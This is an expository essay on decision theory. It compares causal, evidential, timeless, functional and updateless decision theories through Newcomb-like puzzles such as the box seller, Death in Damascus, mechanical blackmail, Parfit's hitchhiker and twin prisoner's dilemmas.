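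In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz defends a different version of CDT, in which an agent should maximise expected utility by the beliefs he has when he chooses, including which way he is leaning, rather than those he held before deliberating. The buyer then can't settle on any option. If he is about to buy box 1, box 2 looks full, and if he is about to buy neither, both look full. Schwarz concludes that the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and does better than an EDT agent, who gains nothing.

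If the seller can foresee the buyer's final choice, the problem has no stable solution. Schwarz thinks that buying nothing is then intuitively better than buying a box, but he could understand someone who said that rationality neither requires nor forbids any of the options. This defence therefore works best against a seller with limited predictive powers. If the buyer is a program and the seller has read its code, the defence doesn't clearly require the program to keep its dollar.

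Schwarz is more troubled by a game from Dmitri Gallow in which staying undecided does not help. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, with A following C. A predictor has put nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next box, and a $100 debt in the previous one. Suppose the agent has picked A. If the agent is going to keep it, B probably holds $100, so swapping would gain $40 after the fee. If the agent is going to swap, A probably holds the debt and B nothing, so swapping is again better by $40.

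CDT therefore recommends the swap in either case. If the predictor is perfect, the CDT agent ends up with an empty box and loses $60, while an EDT agent keeps her box and breaks even. Schwarz accepts that this is CDT's advice and admits it seems odd. He replies that the predictor has put a debt in the box the CDT agent picks first and nothing in the EDT agent's, so the game favours EDT agents much as Newcomb's problem does. Anyone unsatisfied by that reply in Newcomb's problem will also be unsatisfied here, where the agent loses $60 of her own money.

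A causal theorist could also change how CDT handles uncertainty. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the buyer could consider several probability distributions, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and another on which box 2 is, and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Neither box is then worth $1, so he buys nothing. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is $1,000 better on every distribution. The box-seller case therefore counts against the usual form of CDT, in which an agent maximises expected utility on a single probability distribution, but it does not force a causal theorist to become a one-boxer.

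### Death in Damascus

The box-seller's trick resembles an older puzzle, which Gibbard and Harper brought into decision theory in 1978. Death meets a man in Damascus and tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there, because Death's appointment book had listed Aleppo from the start.

Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, give the story numbers. The agent values survival at $1,000, and fleeing costs $1. Death chose a city yesterday on the basis of a perfect prediction, and the agent survives only if she is in the other one. Let s be her probability that she will stay, which is also her probability that Death will be in Damascus. By CDT's reckoning, her options are worth

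staying: 1,000 × (1 − s)

fleeing: 1,000 × s − 1

If she is 90% sure that she will stay, staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899. So she becomes more inclined to flee, but that makes it more likely that Death is in Aleppo, and staying starts to look better. On James Joyce's account of CDT, she keeps adjusting her beliefs until both options look worth $499.50, which happens when s, her probability of staying, is 0.5005. But staying will get her nothing and fleeing will cost her $1, because she dies either way.

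At this point Joyce permits her to flee or stay, and Arntzenius holds that CDT tells her only what to believe. Soares and Levinstein assume she decides by tossing a mental coin weighted to match her probabilities. On that assumption, she flees and wastes the dollar just under half the time.

In Arif Ahmed's 2014 version, fleeing is now free, and a stranger offers to sell the agent a truly random coin for $1. Death can foresee whether she will buy the coin, but not how it will land. She has an even chance of survival if she buys it and uses it to choose the city, but will certainly die otherwise.

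A CDT agent declines the coin. Staying looks worth $1,000 × (1 − s) and fleeing $1,000 × s. These add up to $1,000, so one of them always looks worth at least $500, while the coin is worth $499, which is half of $1,000 minus its $1 price. As in the box-seller case, when the apparent values of two options have a fixed sum, one of them always looks worth at least half that sum, even if the agent knows that whichever she takes will turn out badly.

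Yudkowsky and Soares call it wildly irrational to refuse to pay a dollar for an even chance of survival. Schwarz says that most causal theorists would deny that CDT gets the case wrong. His reply to the box-seller suggests one way to deny it. If Death could not foresee how the agent's indecision would end, the agent would already have an even chance of survival and would not need the coin. Ahmed's setup rules this out, because Death foresees everything except how the coin will land.

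Soares and Levinstein allow that some version of CDT might recommend buying the coin, so they add a case that they think no standard version can handle. The agent may stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay to climb Mount Olympus, where anyone who dies gets to talk with the gods. Her payoffs, net of the cost of the climb, are:

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
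| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Since Death will be wherever she is, she can expect $500 on Olympus and nothing in either city. But both cities dominate Olympus, so a CDT agent never goes there. This example adds less to the case against CDT than it seems to, because a causal theorist will reply, as in the argument for two-boxing, that if Death is already on Olympus, the agent gets $1,000 by staying away and only $500 by going. Ahmed's coin is a harder case for CDT, since no other option dominates buying it.

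### Blackmail that depends on a forecast

Some predictors threaten an agent instead of selling her something. Yudkowsky and Soares take their example, "mechanical blackmail", from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her target $1,000,000 each if it became public. She has written a program that will publish it unless the target sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program once it starts. She therefore runs it only if she predicts the target will pay.

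CDT and EDT agents who receive the blackmail letter compare losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pay. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she blackmails them. An FDT agent refuses, because she compares what would happen if her decision function led to payment with what would happen if it led to refusal. A perfect predictor therefore never blackmails her.

An imperfect predictor will sometimes blackmail an agent who would refuse to pay. Let e be the probability that she mistakes a refuser for a payer. Always paying costs $1,000, since payers always get the letter, and always refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average. Refusing is therefore cheaper as long as e is below 0.1%. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, e is 0.09%, so refusing costs $900 on average. They add that an FDT agent would pay if e were 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average. They may have meant 0.11%,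 at which refusing costs $1,100.

This threshold assumes that the blackmailer uses her forecast to decide whether to send the letter. If she sends it to everyone, refusing to pay doesn't make an agent less likely to get it, so an FDT agent pays too.

Sometimes an EDT agent gives in to a predictor and a CDT agent does not. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, an agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows the truth sends her a letter demanding $1,000. He explains that he sent it only because either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will refuse. An EDT agent pays, because paying is then a sure sign that the house has no termites. A CDT agent keeps her money, because paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* makes a similar point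 with an artificial agent that trades shares and uses EDT, and a researcher who has read its source code.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz notes that a CDT agent can resist blackmail if it has different desires. CDT tells someone proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in to refuse, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone. In mechanical blackmail, this agent would have to value not giving in at more than $999,000, the difference between the two losses. Schwarz says that to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cares about others, and he recommends Brian Skyrms's and Simon Blackburn's work on how evolution could have produced such agents.

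This is a reasonable answer to the claim that evolution or a sensible engineer would have abandoned CDT. It does not show that CDT serves an agent who, like the box buyer, wants only money. Pride would not obviously help the buyer, because the seller makes no threat.

### Paying to bind oneself

The victim of mechanical blackmail would like to be known as someone who refuses. If she could bind herself to refuse before the blackmailer makes the forecast, CDT would recommend paying up to $1,000 for that commitment when the forecast is perfect, or up to $100 when e is 0.0009.

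The ability to bind oneself to a future action is worth far more in the Parfit's hitchhiker problem. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she promises to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the promise, but can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. For the agent, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000.

Once she is in the city, a CDT agent has nothing to gain by paying. She knows this in the desert, so she cannot honestly promise to pay. The driver detects the lie 99% of the time and leaves her there, so her expected loss is $990,000. If the driver also wrongly disbelieves 1% of honest promises, an agent who would pay has an expected loss of $10,990, made up of $10,000 from being left behind and $990 from the fee. A CDT agent would therefore spend up to $979,010 on a device that forced her to pay on arrival.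 CDT recommends this because binding herself would cause the driver to believe her.

The same holds in Newcomb's problem if she can act before the predictor does. At 99% accuracy, she would pay up to $979,000 for a device that bound her to one-boxing. In the smoking lesion case, as in Yudkowsky's thought experiment about precommitments, she would turn down a device that stopped her from smoking unless someone paid her at least $1,000 for the lost pleasure. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Simon Burgess's 2004 paper on Newcomb's problem for this contrast. The contrast depends only on what each device would cause, so a causal theorist can accept it and still say that the two problems are alike after the prediction.

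### What a self-modifying CDT agent would become

Binding oneself separately for each problem takes a lot of resources and requires knowing in advance which problems will arise. An agent that could rewrite its own decision procedure could deal with all of them at once. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a CDT agent with this ability would stop using CDT in future dilemmas but keep using it in any Newcomb-like problem already under way.

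Suppose a CDT agent rewrites itself on Wednesday and faces two Newcomb problems on Saturday. One predictor scanned it on Tuesday and the other on Thursday. The rewrite can affect what Thursday's scan shows, so CDT favours a new procedure that one-boxes for that predictor. The rewrite cannot affect Tuesday's scan, so the new procedure two-boxes for the other predictor and takes the extra $1,000. If both predictors are 99% accurate, the agent averages $990,000 from one and $11,000 from the other, although it faces the same kind of boxes on the same day. Its choice depends on when the predictor gathered the information, so it would also two-box if the forecast were made on Friday from Tuesday's scan.

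The agent now one-boxes only for predictors that examined it after a particular Wednesday. An FDT agent would one-box for the earlier predictor too, as would an EDT agent on the standard account. By CDT's standards on that Wednesday, the agent's design is right, because one-boxing for the earlier predictor would give up $1,000 and cause nothing good.

The date matters in the same way in the box-seller game. If the buyer could rewrite himself before Sunday's prediction, he would become someone who buys nothing. If he could do so only on Monday, he would again treat the prediction as settled, value one of the boxes at $1.50 or more, and buy it. He would save the $0.20 fee but still lose $0.25 on average.

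Yudkowsky and Soares think that a theory is a poor candidate for the correct account of rational choice if following it means abandoning it at the first opportunity. They report that Burgess and Joyce accept the change of advice over time and regard it as rational. That position is at least consistent, because CDT judges acts by their effects, and the effects of a rewrite depend on when it happens. But a CDT agent able to edit itself would not remain a CDT agent for long, so anyone who wants to know how such agents would behave should study what they would turn into.

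### If it is rational to bind oneself, is it rational to act that way unbound?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as if one had precommitted. An agent who does this gets the benefit of precommitment without paying for a device to bind itself.

The inference can't hold for every kind of binding. Someone might sensibly accept $1,000 to swallow a pill that will make her burn $10 tomorrow, but that doesn't give anyone who hasn't swallowed it a reason to burn $10. The $1,000 is a reward for taking the pill, whereas a predictor rewards the act she foresees, however it comes about. The word "predictably" limits Yudkowsky and Soares's principle to cases with such a predictor, and the dispute is about whether the principle holds even in those cases.

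Gauthier's proposal to evaluate plans, which Schwarz thinks FDT closely resembles, is an attempt to make the inference hold. The proposal leaves open when the agent should evaluate the plan, and Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the timing can change what she should do. They consider a version of CDT on which the agent follows the policy she would have wanted to bind herself to before the first decision in the problem. Suppose she decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. Her first decision comes before the scan, so she should one-box. Without the peppermint decision, her first decision comes after the scan, so she should two-box. It is hard to believe that a choice about a sweet could make this difference. A defender of the inference therefore needs a starting point that does not depend on when the agent's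 first decision happens to fall, and theories that choose by policy are attempts to provide one.

Many people feel that the rescued agent in Parfit's hitchhiker ought to pay, which seems to support the inference. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that her choice has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. In both, she has already received something worth $1,000,000 because someone predicted that she would then give up $1,000. Yet the most common view is that she should take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people may judge the cases differently because dying in the desert is a vivid image, or because betraying a rescuer is wrong. If betrayal is the reason, a CDT agent with ordinary moral feelings would pay the driver too, and the case is poor evidence about what a purely selfish agent should do.

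Schwarz rejects the inference in a blog post, *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. Schwarz says it is uncontroversial that an agent who can commit herself to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. But by committing herself, she turns her later self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. On this view, a bound agent's success shows that binding was a good choice, but does not show how an unbound agent should choose once the boxes are on the table.

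He develops the point in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, which discusses a two-stage problem from Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing what is in the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The totals are:

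| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, then bet that the prediction was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, then bet that it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, then bet that the prediction was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, then bet that it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

When the bet comes, a CDT agent who trusts the predictor bets that the prediction was right. Because she knows this in advance and expects the predictor to have foreseen one-boxing, she one-boxes. But she would be $50 better off two-boxing and betting that the prediction was wrong, whatever the predictor had predicted. Ahmed concludes that causal theorists can't consistently rely on dominance for single choices, since their theory violates it for sequences of choices.

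Schwarz replies that an agent controls only what she does now, so she should treat her later acts as if they were another person's. Two people in a prisoner's dilemma can each choose rationally and still both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Likewise, an agent's best plan may include steps that are not rational to take when the time comes.

In Ahmed's example, this answer is convincing. If the predictor is reliable, the CDT agent leaves with about $125, and someone who followed the dominating plan would probably lose $25. The answer is less satisfying in the case of the box buyer who pays $0.20 on Monday. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that in Newcomb's problem the prediction is made after the agent can bind himself but before he chooses, which explains why the advice changes. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. Schwarz can answer that the buyer does not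 control on Monday what he will do on Tuesday, and that someone who is going to buy a box does well to pay $0.20 to prevent it. But this explains only the fee and does not defend buying the box, and Schwarz himself does not find it appealing to say that buying is right.

Schwarz's clearest example against the inference is a blackmail case in which a person can escape ruin by making a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is an extremely reliable but not infallible predictor, and the victim is certain that nothing like this will happen to her again, so refusing would not deter anyone. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse rarely receive such demands. Schwarz thinks this is insane, since the demand has already arrived and she can no longer avoid it. Yudkowsky and Soares would call it irrational to pay. Schwarz grants that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other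 accepts.

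## How does timeless decision theory reach one-boxing?

Timeless decision theory (TDT) recommends one-boxing even to an agent who has made no commitment and chooses after the prediction. Like CDT, it evaluates a choice by setting one variable in a graph and working out what follows. A CDT agent sets her physical act, which comes too late to affect the prediction, while a TDT agent sets the output of the computation by which she decides. The prediction depends on that output too. The dispute about TDT is largely over whether an agent may treat such an output as something she sets.

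### Two calculators

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) introduces the idea with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, each about to multiply 678 by 987. An observer has inspected both, transistor by transistor, and knows they work. She has not done the multiplication herself but has learned that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and gives each a probability of one half. She is sure that both screens will show the same number, although no signal could travel between them in time.

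An ordinary causal graph can't represent what she believes. In such a grach, two events that don't affect each other are correlated only through a common cause, such as the factory that made both calculators. Once she knows the physical state of each calculator, knowing about the factory adds nothing, so the graph treats the two displays as independent. She would then have to give a 25% probability to Mongolia showing 669,186 while Neptune shows 669,168. That would make a bet paying $100 in that case worth $25 to her, although no sensible person would pay even ten cents for it.

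Yudkowsky fixes this by adding a node for the result of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display. Nobody can observe this node directly, but anyone who sees one display can infer the result and therefore the other display. He claims that uncertainty about the result of a computation follows the same rules as uncertainty about an unobserved cause, not that numbers physically move objects. In *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, Altair (2013) reduces the method to two steps. The agent first gives all physical instances of the same calculation a common parent node that stands for its result, then treats her own decision procedure as one of these calculations.

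Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. Two systems that compute the same function both depend on it, so both would behave differently if its output were different, although neither affects the other. They need not share a history, since humans and aliens could each discover arithmetic and build calculators that agree. Causal dependence is a special case, as when a scribe in Paris copies down whatever a calculator displays and so would write something different if the output were different. Coincidental similarities do not count. If her calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

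### The graph for Newcomb's problem

Yudkowsky then imagines a predictor who works as mechanically as the calculators. Andy is a person whose mind runs on a computer, so an experimenter can copy him exactly. She copies him at 7 a.m., runs the copy through the whole experiment, and fills the opaque box only if the copy takes that box alone. The original Andy chooses at 8 a.m.

In the graph, arrows run from Andy's state at 7 a.m. to the copy's choice and his own choice, from the copy's choice to the contents of the box, and from the contents and Andy's own choice to his payoff. Yudkowsky adds a node for the output of Andy's decision computation, with arrows to both choices. As with the calculators, someone who knew every detail of Andy's state at 7 a.m. could still be unsure of this output, and would still expect the two choices to match.

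This also lets TDT avoid the tickle defence. Eells's EDT agent two-boxes because she already knows the beliefs and desires behind the forecast. A TDT agent may know her starting state equally well. But until she finishes deliberating, she does not know what decision that state leads to, and the forecast depends on that decision.

In an earlier blog post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky condensed the theory into a rule to choose "as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". In the notation used earlier for CDT, this becomes

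EU_TDT(a) = Σⱼ P(oⱼ | do(my computation outputs a)) × U(oⱼ)

Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate. If the agent sets the output to one-boxing, she takes one box and the box is 99% likely to be full. If she sets it to two-boxing, she takes both and the opaque box is 99% likely to be empty. The two outputs are worth

one-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

two-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

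EDT gives the same figures, but TDT reaches them by intervening on a node instead of conditioning on an act. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with a choice between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes the agent do the opposite of what she would have done, and she must then pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. An EDT agent who is almost certain she will take the $1 regards taking the $100 as a sign that a ray has hit her, so she takes the $1. CDT and FDT agents take the $100, because neither their acts nor the outputs of their decision functions affect cosmic rays.

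Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent can only consider two-boxing by supposing that her decision function outputs two-boxing. In that case, a predictor who had modelled the function would probably have left the box empty. On this view, an agent who knows she is going to one-box can be 99% sure that the box is full and still have no reason to take both. She need not believe that her choice sends a signal into the past.

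Yudkowsky's main argument for intervening on the output is that CDT requires the agent to imagine something he can see is inconsistent. If Andy considers taking one box while assuming that his copy took two, he is imagining one computation with two different results. He also treats himself as a special case, because after watching a thousand correct predictions he would infer from another player's one-boxing that the box was full, but he refuses to reason this way about himself. Yudkowsky admits that a TDT agent also imagines impossible worlds, since a fixed computation has only one possible output and she has to consider others, but he says that she does not yet know which of these worlds are impossible.

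As Yudkowsky acknowledges, a causal theorist can accept the new graph as a description of what to believe about the boxes and still reject the rule, because she thinks an agent should set only her physical act. Yudkowsky gives a good argument for this position. If an outside force that the predictor could not foresee presses the one-box button for a CDT agent, the box will be empty, as CDT implies. A TDT agent who decides to try two-boxing will also find the box empty, as TDT implies, because the predictor will have foreseen her decision. These tests don't settle the dispute, because the first changes only the act and the second changes the reasoning behind it.

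### Why the same rule recommends smoking

In the smoking lesion problem, the output of the agent's computation has an arrow to her act but none to the lesion or the cancer. Setting the output to "smoke" therefore gives her the pleasure of smoking and leaves her risk of cancer unchanged.

Yudkowsky prefers an example about chewing gum, because everyone knows that smoking really does cause cancer. In his version, a gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum, which gives some protection. The death rates are:

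| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Lacks the gene | 8% | 11% |

Chewing gum is better with or without the gene, but an EDT agent avoids it because chewing is a sign of the gene. To explain this correlation, Yudkowsky supposes that the gene determines which of two decision procedures a person uses. People without the gene follow EDT and avoid gum, while carriers follow another procedure that tells them to chew. If that procedure told them to avoid gum, all carriers would avoid it, so avoiding gum would no longer be a sign of lacking the gene, and more carriers would die. A carrier who thinks "If I avoided gum, I would probably lack the gene" is imagining that her own decision changes while everyone else who uses her procedure still chews.

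Yudkowsky and Soares do the calculation for smoking. They assume that people with the lesion value smoking at $1,000 and people without it value smoking at −$1, so the lesion determines which of two decision functions an agent has. The agent cannot tell which one she has, and she assigns probability p to having the lesion. If she has it, she evaluates her function's outputs by a smoker's values. She finds "smoke" better than "refrain" by p × $1,000, because this function controls her act only if she has the lesion. At p = 20%, the advantage is $200. Her probability of having the lesion stays at p whichever output she considers.

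They give this result little weight. They call the smoking lesion problem badly confused and recommend that philosophers abandon it, because it requires an agent who does not know her own desires. If she lived among EDT agents, none of them would smoke, so there would be no correlation between smoking and cancer. The problem still shows that one rule can recommend both one-boxing and smoking, but it is weak evidence against EDT. The termite letter is a better case, because an EDT agent pays the blackmailer even if she has perfect self-knowledge.

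### Playing against a twin

Yudkowsky and Soares's first example of a prisoner's dilemma is a game between an agent and her exact psychological twin. They choose in separate rooms without communicating, and both know that they reason in the same way. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs in Newcomb's problem, with cooperation in place of one-boxing and the twin's choice in place of the forecast. Lewis argued in 1979, and they agree, that the two problems have the same structure. In both, whether the agent gets $1,000,000 depends on something she can't causally affect (the forecast or the twin's choice), and she can add $1,000 either way. The twin isn't trying to predict anyone and may choose at the same moment as the agent, but these differences don't change what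 the agent's choice causes or what it is evidence for.

A causal theorist like Lewis takes the comparison as a reason to defect, and twins who follow CDT get $1,000 each. A TDT agent adds a node to her causal graph for the output of the reasoning she shares with her twin, with arrows to both choices. If the output is to cooperate, both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. If it is to defect, both defect and she gets $1,000. She ignores the outcomes in which the twins choose differently, because they would require the same computation to have two different outputs, and so she cooperates.

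Few opponents are exact twins, so Altair gives a TDT agent's opponent two possible parent nodes, one for TDT and one for any other procedure. The agent cooperates if she knows that her opponent also uses TDT, and defects if she knows that her opponent cooperates unconditionally. In other cases, her choice depends on the probabilities. In the ordinary dilemma, with the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if she expects all non-TDT opponents to defect, she should cooperate when her chance of facing a TDT opponent is above one third. If she expects them all to cooperate, the threshold rises to one half, because she gains more by defecting against them. Altair thinks an agent can often reasonably expect her opponent to reason much as she does, but he offers no evidence that real opponents are so alike.

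A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* described a game in which a TDT agent would rather have a CDT program play for her. Mutual cooperation pays 5 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets nothing. The opponents are TDT programs that think they are equally likely to face a TDT program or a CDT program. They calculate that cooperating is worth 2.5 and defecting 1, so they cooperate. A CDT program playing against them therefore gets 6, while a TDT program gets 5. Yudkowsky replied that the game fell outside the class of problems his claims covered, because the opponents respond to how a player's decision depends on theirs, and not simply to what the player decides. This defends the theory only by excluding a kind of opponent that TDT agents might well meet.

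### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky's 2010 paper describes the core of the procedure but postpones a full formal statement. Functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT, comes with a formula. Yudkowsky and Soares set it beside CDT's:

CDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here P is the agent's probability distribution, G is her graph, x is what she has observed, and E(V | …) is expected utility. In the second formula, the FDT(P, G, x) inside the brackets is the name of a node in G. She can have a node for her own output without yet knowing its value, so the definition is not viciously circular.

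In the CDT formula, the agent intervenes on the node for her physical act, while in the FDT formula she intervenes on the node for the output of her decision function. A CDT agent also conditions on her observation x, so she considers only worlds in which she observes x. An FDT agent uses x only to pick out the node to intervene on, which is the output of her function when its input is x.

The second difference matters when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Suppose a 99% accurate predictor fills the second box only if she expects the agent to one-box on seeing it full. A CDT agent who sees a full box compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both. An FDT agent asks which output her function should give in response to a full box, without assuming that the box is full. If the output is to one-box, she has a 99% chance of $1,000,000 and a 1% chance of finding the box empty and taking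 the other $1,000, for an expected $990,010. If the output is to two-box, she has a 99% chance of $1,000 and a 1% chance of $1,001,000, for an expected $11,000. So when she sees a full box, she takes only that box and leaves the $1,000.

### Where does the graph come from?

FDT's formula takes the graph G as given. FDT recommends both one-boxing and smoking because the graph has an arrow from the agent's output to the forecast and none to the lesion. It is fairly obvious where to draw the arrows in these thought experiments, but a real agent would have to find out which things in the world depend on the output of her decision function.

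Pearl has explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has done the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence. They call this "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory". The problem is hard because a function has only one possible output for a given input. To consider any other output, the agent has to work out what would be true if something logically impossible were true. Asking what would happen if she used a different decision function doesn't avoid this problem, because she would have to suppose that everyone who predicts her real function predicts as if it had changed.

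Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though its falsehood may be impossible, and that people can sometimes notice when others are predicting them. So an agent could plausibly manage with rules of thumb. But these observations don't determine where she should draw the arrows, and two FDT agents who draw them differently may make opposite choices in the same situation.

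The problem arises even with Newcomb's predictor if she does not run an exact copy of the agent. She might reach the agent's answer by a shorter route, as the schoolboy Gauss reportedly did when he summed the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one. Yudkowsky lets two computations share a node if they provably have the same output. If the predictor is merely very accurate, he draws an arrow from the agent's output to the forecast and attaches a probability to it, as in the 99% calculation above. He calls this reasoning somewhat ad hoc and suspects that such graphs are poorly suited to uncertainty about mathematics. Altair also lists where to place these nodes and what probabilities to give them as open problems.

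Later work has made FDT's structure clearer without solving this problem. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, give each variable in a graph a companion that stands for the rule that determines it. The companion of the agent's act is her decision rule, and the forecast depends on that rule. They call a theory "updateless" if it chooses a decision rule without conditioning on what the agent has observed, and redefine FDT as an updateless theory that uses a graph of logical dependence. Applying the same distinction to EDT and CDT gives six theories:

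| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One-box | One-box | Defect |
| FDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT one-boxes in both versions of Newcomb's problem without using logical dependence. It differs from FDT only in the twin case, where the two players run the same source code. There, the twin's choice stays the same if the agent imagines changing only her own running copy of the code, but it changes if she imagines the code producing a different policy wherever it runs. A causal theorist can object that updateless CDT one-boxes only because it lets the agent set the rule behind a forecast that is already settled.

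MacDermott and colleagues conclude that FDT still has "an epistemic problem". No one has explained, even in principle, how to learn by experiment what would happen if a computation had a different output. By contrast, a researcher could in principle learn what a CDT agent needs to know by randomly assigning acts to similar agents and recording the results, provided the predictor could not foresee the assignments. MacDermott and colleagues suggest updateless EDT as a substitute for FDT, because it needs only observed correlations and seems to differ from FDT only in questionable problems such as the smoking lesion.

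## Why does updateless decision theory choose a policy instead of an act?

A TDT agent updates on what she has observed, and then asks which output of her decision computation would be best. An agent who follows updateless decision theory (UDT) skips the first step and chooses a policy, which is a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make. She picks the policy that would have looked best before she observed anything, and then does what it prescribes for her situation. The two theories agree in Newcomb's problem, because the agent learns nothing about the opaque box before choosing. They differ when she can see the result of the forecast, or when the predictor responds to what she would have done in a situation that never arose.

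### Dai's proposal

Wei Dai set out the idea in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which did not yet use the name UDT, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. Yudkowsky had discussed TDT on the forum LessWrong but had not published it, and Dai tried to combine ideas from the forum into a coherent alternative.

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S. S has access to its own source code and must return an output for an input X, a string of bits that represents all its memories and sensory data. To compare two outputs, Y and Z, the reader considers what would follow if S returned Y instead of Z on input X. Any program that runs S on X as a subroutine would then receive Y. A program that never runs S would also run differently if it contains another subroutine with the same outputs as S.

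Dai treats the physical universe as such a program. The agent does not know which program describes her world, so she starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each candidate program before she observes anything. She can rarely trace everything a program would do, so Dai gives her a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that estimates how likely each course of events is, given each output. He didn't explain how the subroutine would work, and he called reasoning under mathematical uncertainty an open problem.

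McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the rule formally. On input X, the value of output Y is

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

Here E is one possible history of all the world-programs together, U(E) is its utility, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the mathematical intuition assigns to E if the algorithm returns Y on X. The algorithm returns the output with the highest value.

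Dai's agent does not discard the world-programs that her observations rule out. If a program never runs S on X, and nothing in it depends on what S would return, it adds the same amount to the value of every output, so she can ignore it. But she has to count a program in which someone merely predicts what S would return on X, even if she can see that she isn't in it.

She still responds to evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the next ball is red, and she earns a score that rewards accurate probabilities. The probability she would state after a red first ball affects her score only in runs that begin with a red ball. The second ball is also red in four ninths of those runs, so her best answer is 4/9, as it would be for an updating agent.

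### Two copies and the move to policies

Dai's first version, now called UDT 1.0, picks the best output for the input the agent has received. In February 2010, Dai described a case where this fails. A predictor called Omega copies the agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns her own number and chooses A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

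Copy 1 has to estimate what her choosing A implies about copy 2's choice. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry her choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B. She then expects nothing either way, which can't be right, because the copies could earn $10 each. If her choosing A instead implies that copy 2 chooses B, then A and B both look worth $10 to her, and she may as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so neither gets any money.

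In Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, each copy initially ignores her number and compares whole policies. Two of the four policies assign the same letter to both numbers and earn nothing, while the other two assign different letters and earn $10 for each copy. Both copies do the same calculation and break the tie the same way, say in favour of "A for 1, B for 2". Each then chooses the letter that policy assigns to her own number.

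In the notation used earlier for EDT and CDT, the value of a policy π is

EU_UDT(π) = Σⱼ P(oⱼ | my policy is π) × U(oⱼ)

where P is the agent's prior. She finds the policy with the largest sum and performs the act that it assigns to her observation. The bar shows that she conditions on the policy, as an EDT agent conditions on an act. She does not intervene on a graph as TDT and FDT agents do. This spares her the question of where to draw the arrows, but her mathematical intuition then has to supply the same information about what depends on her choice.

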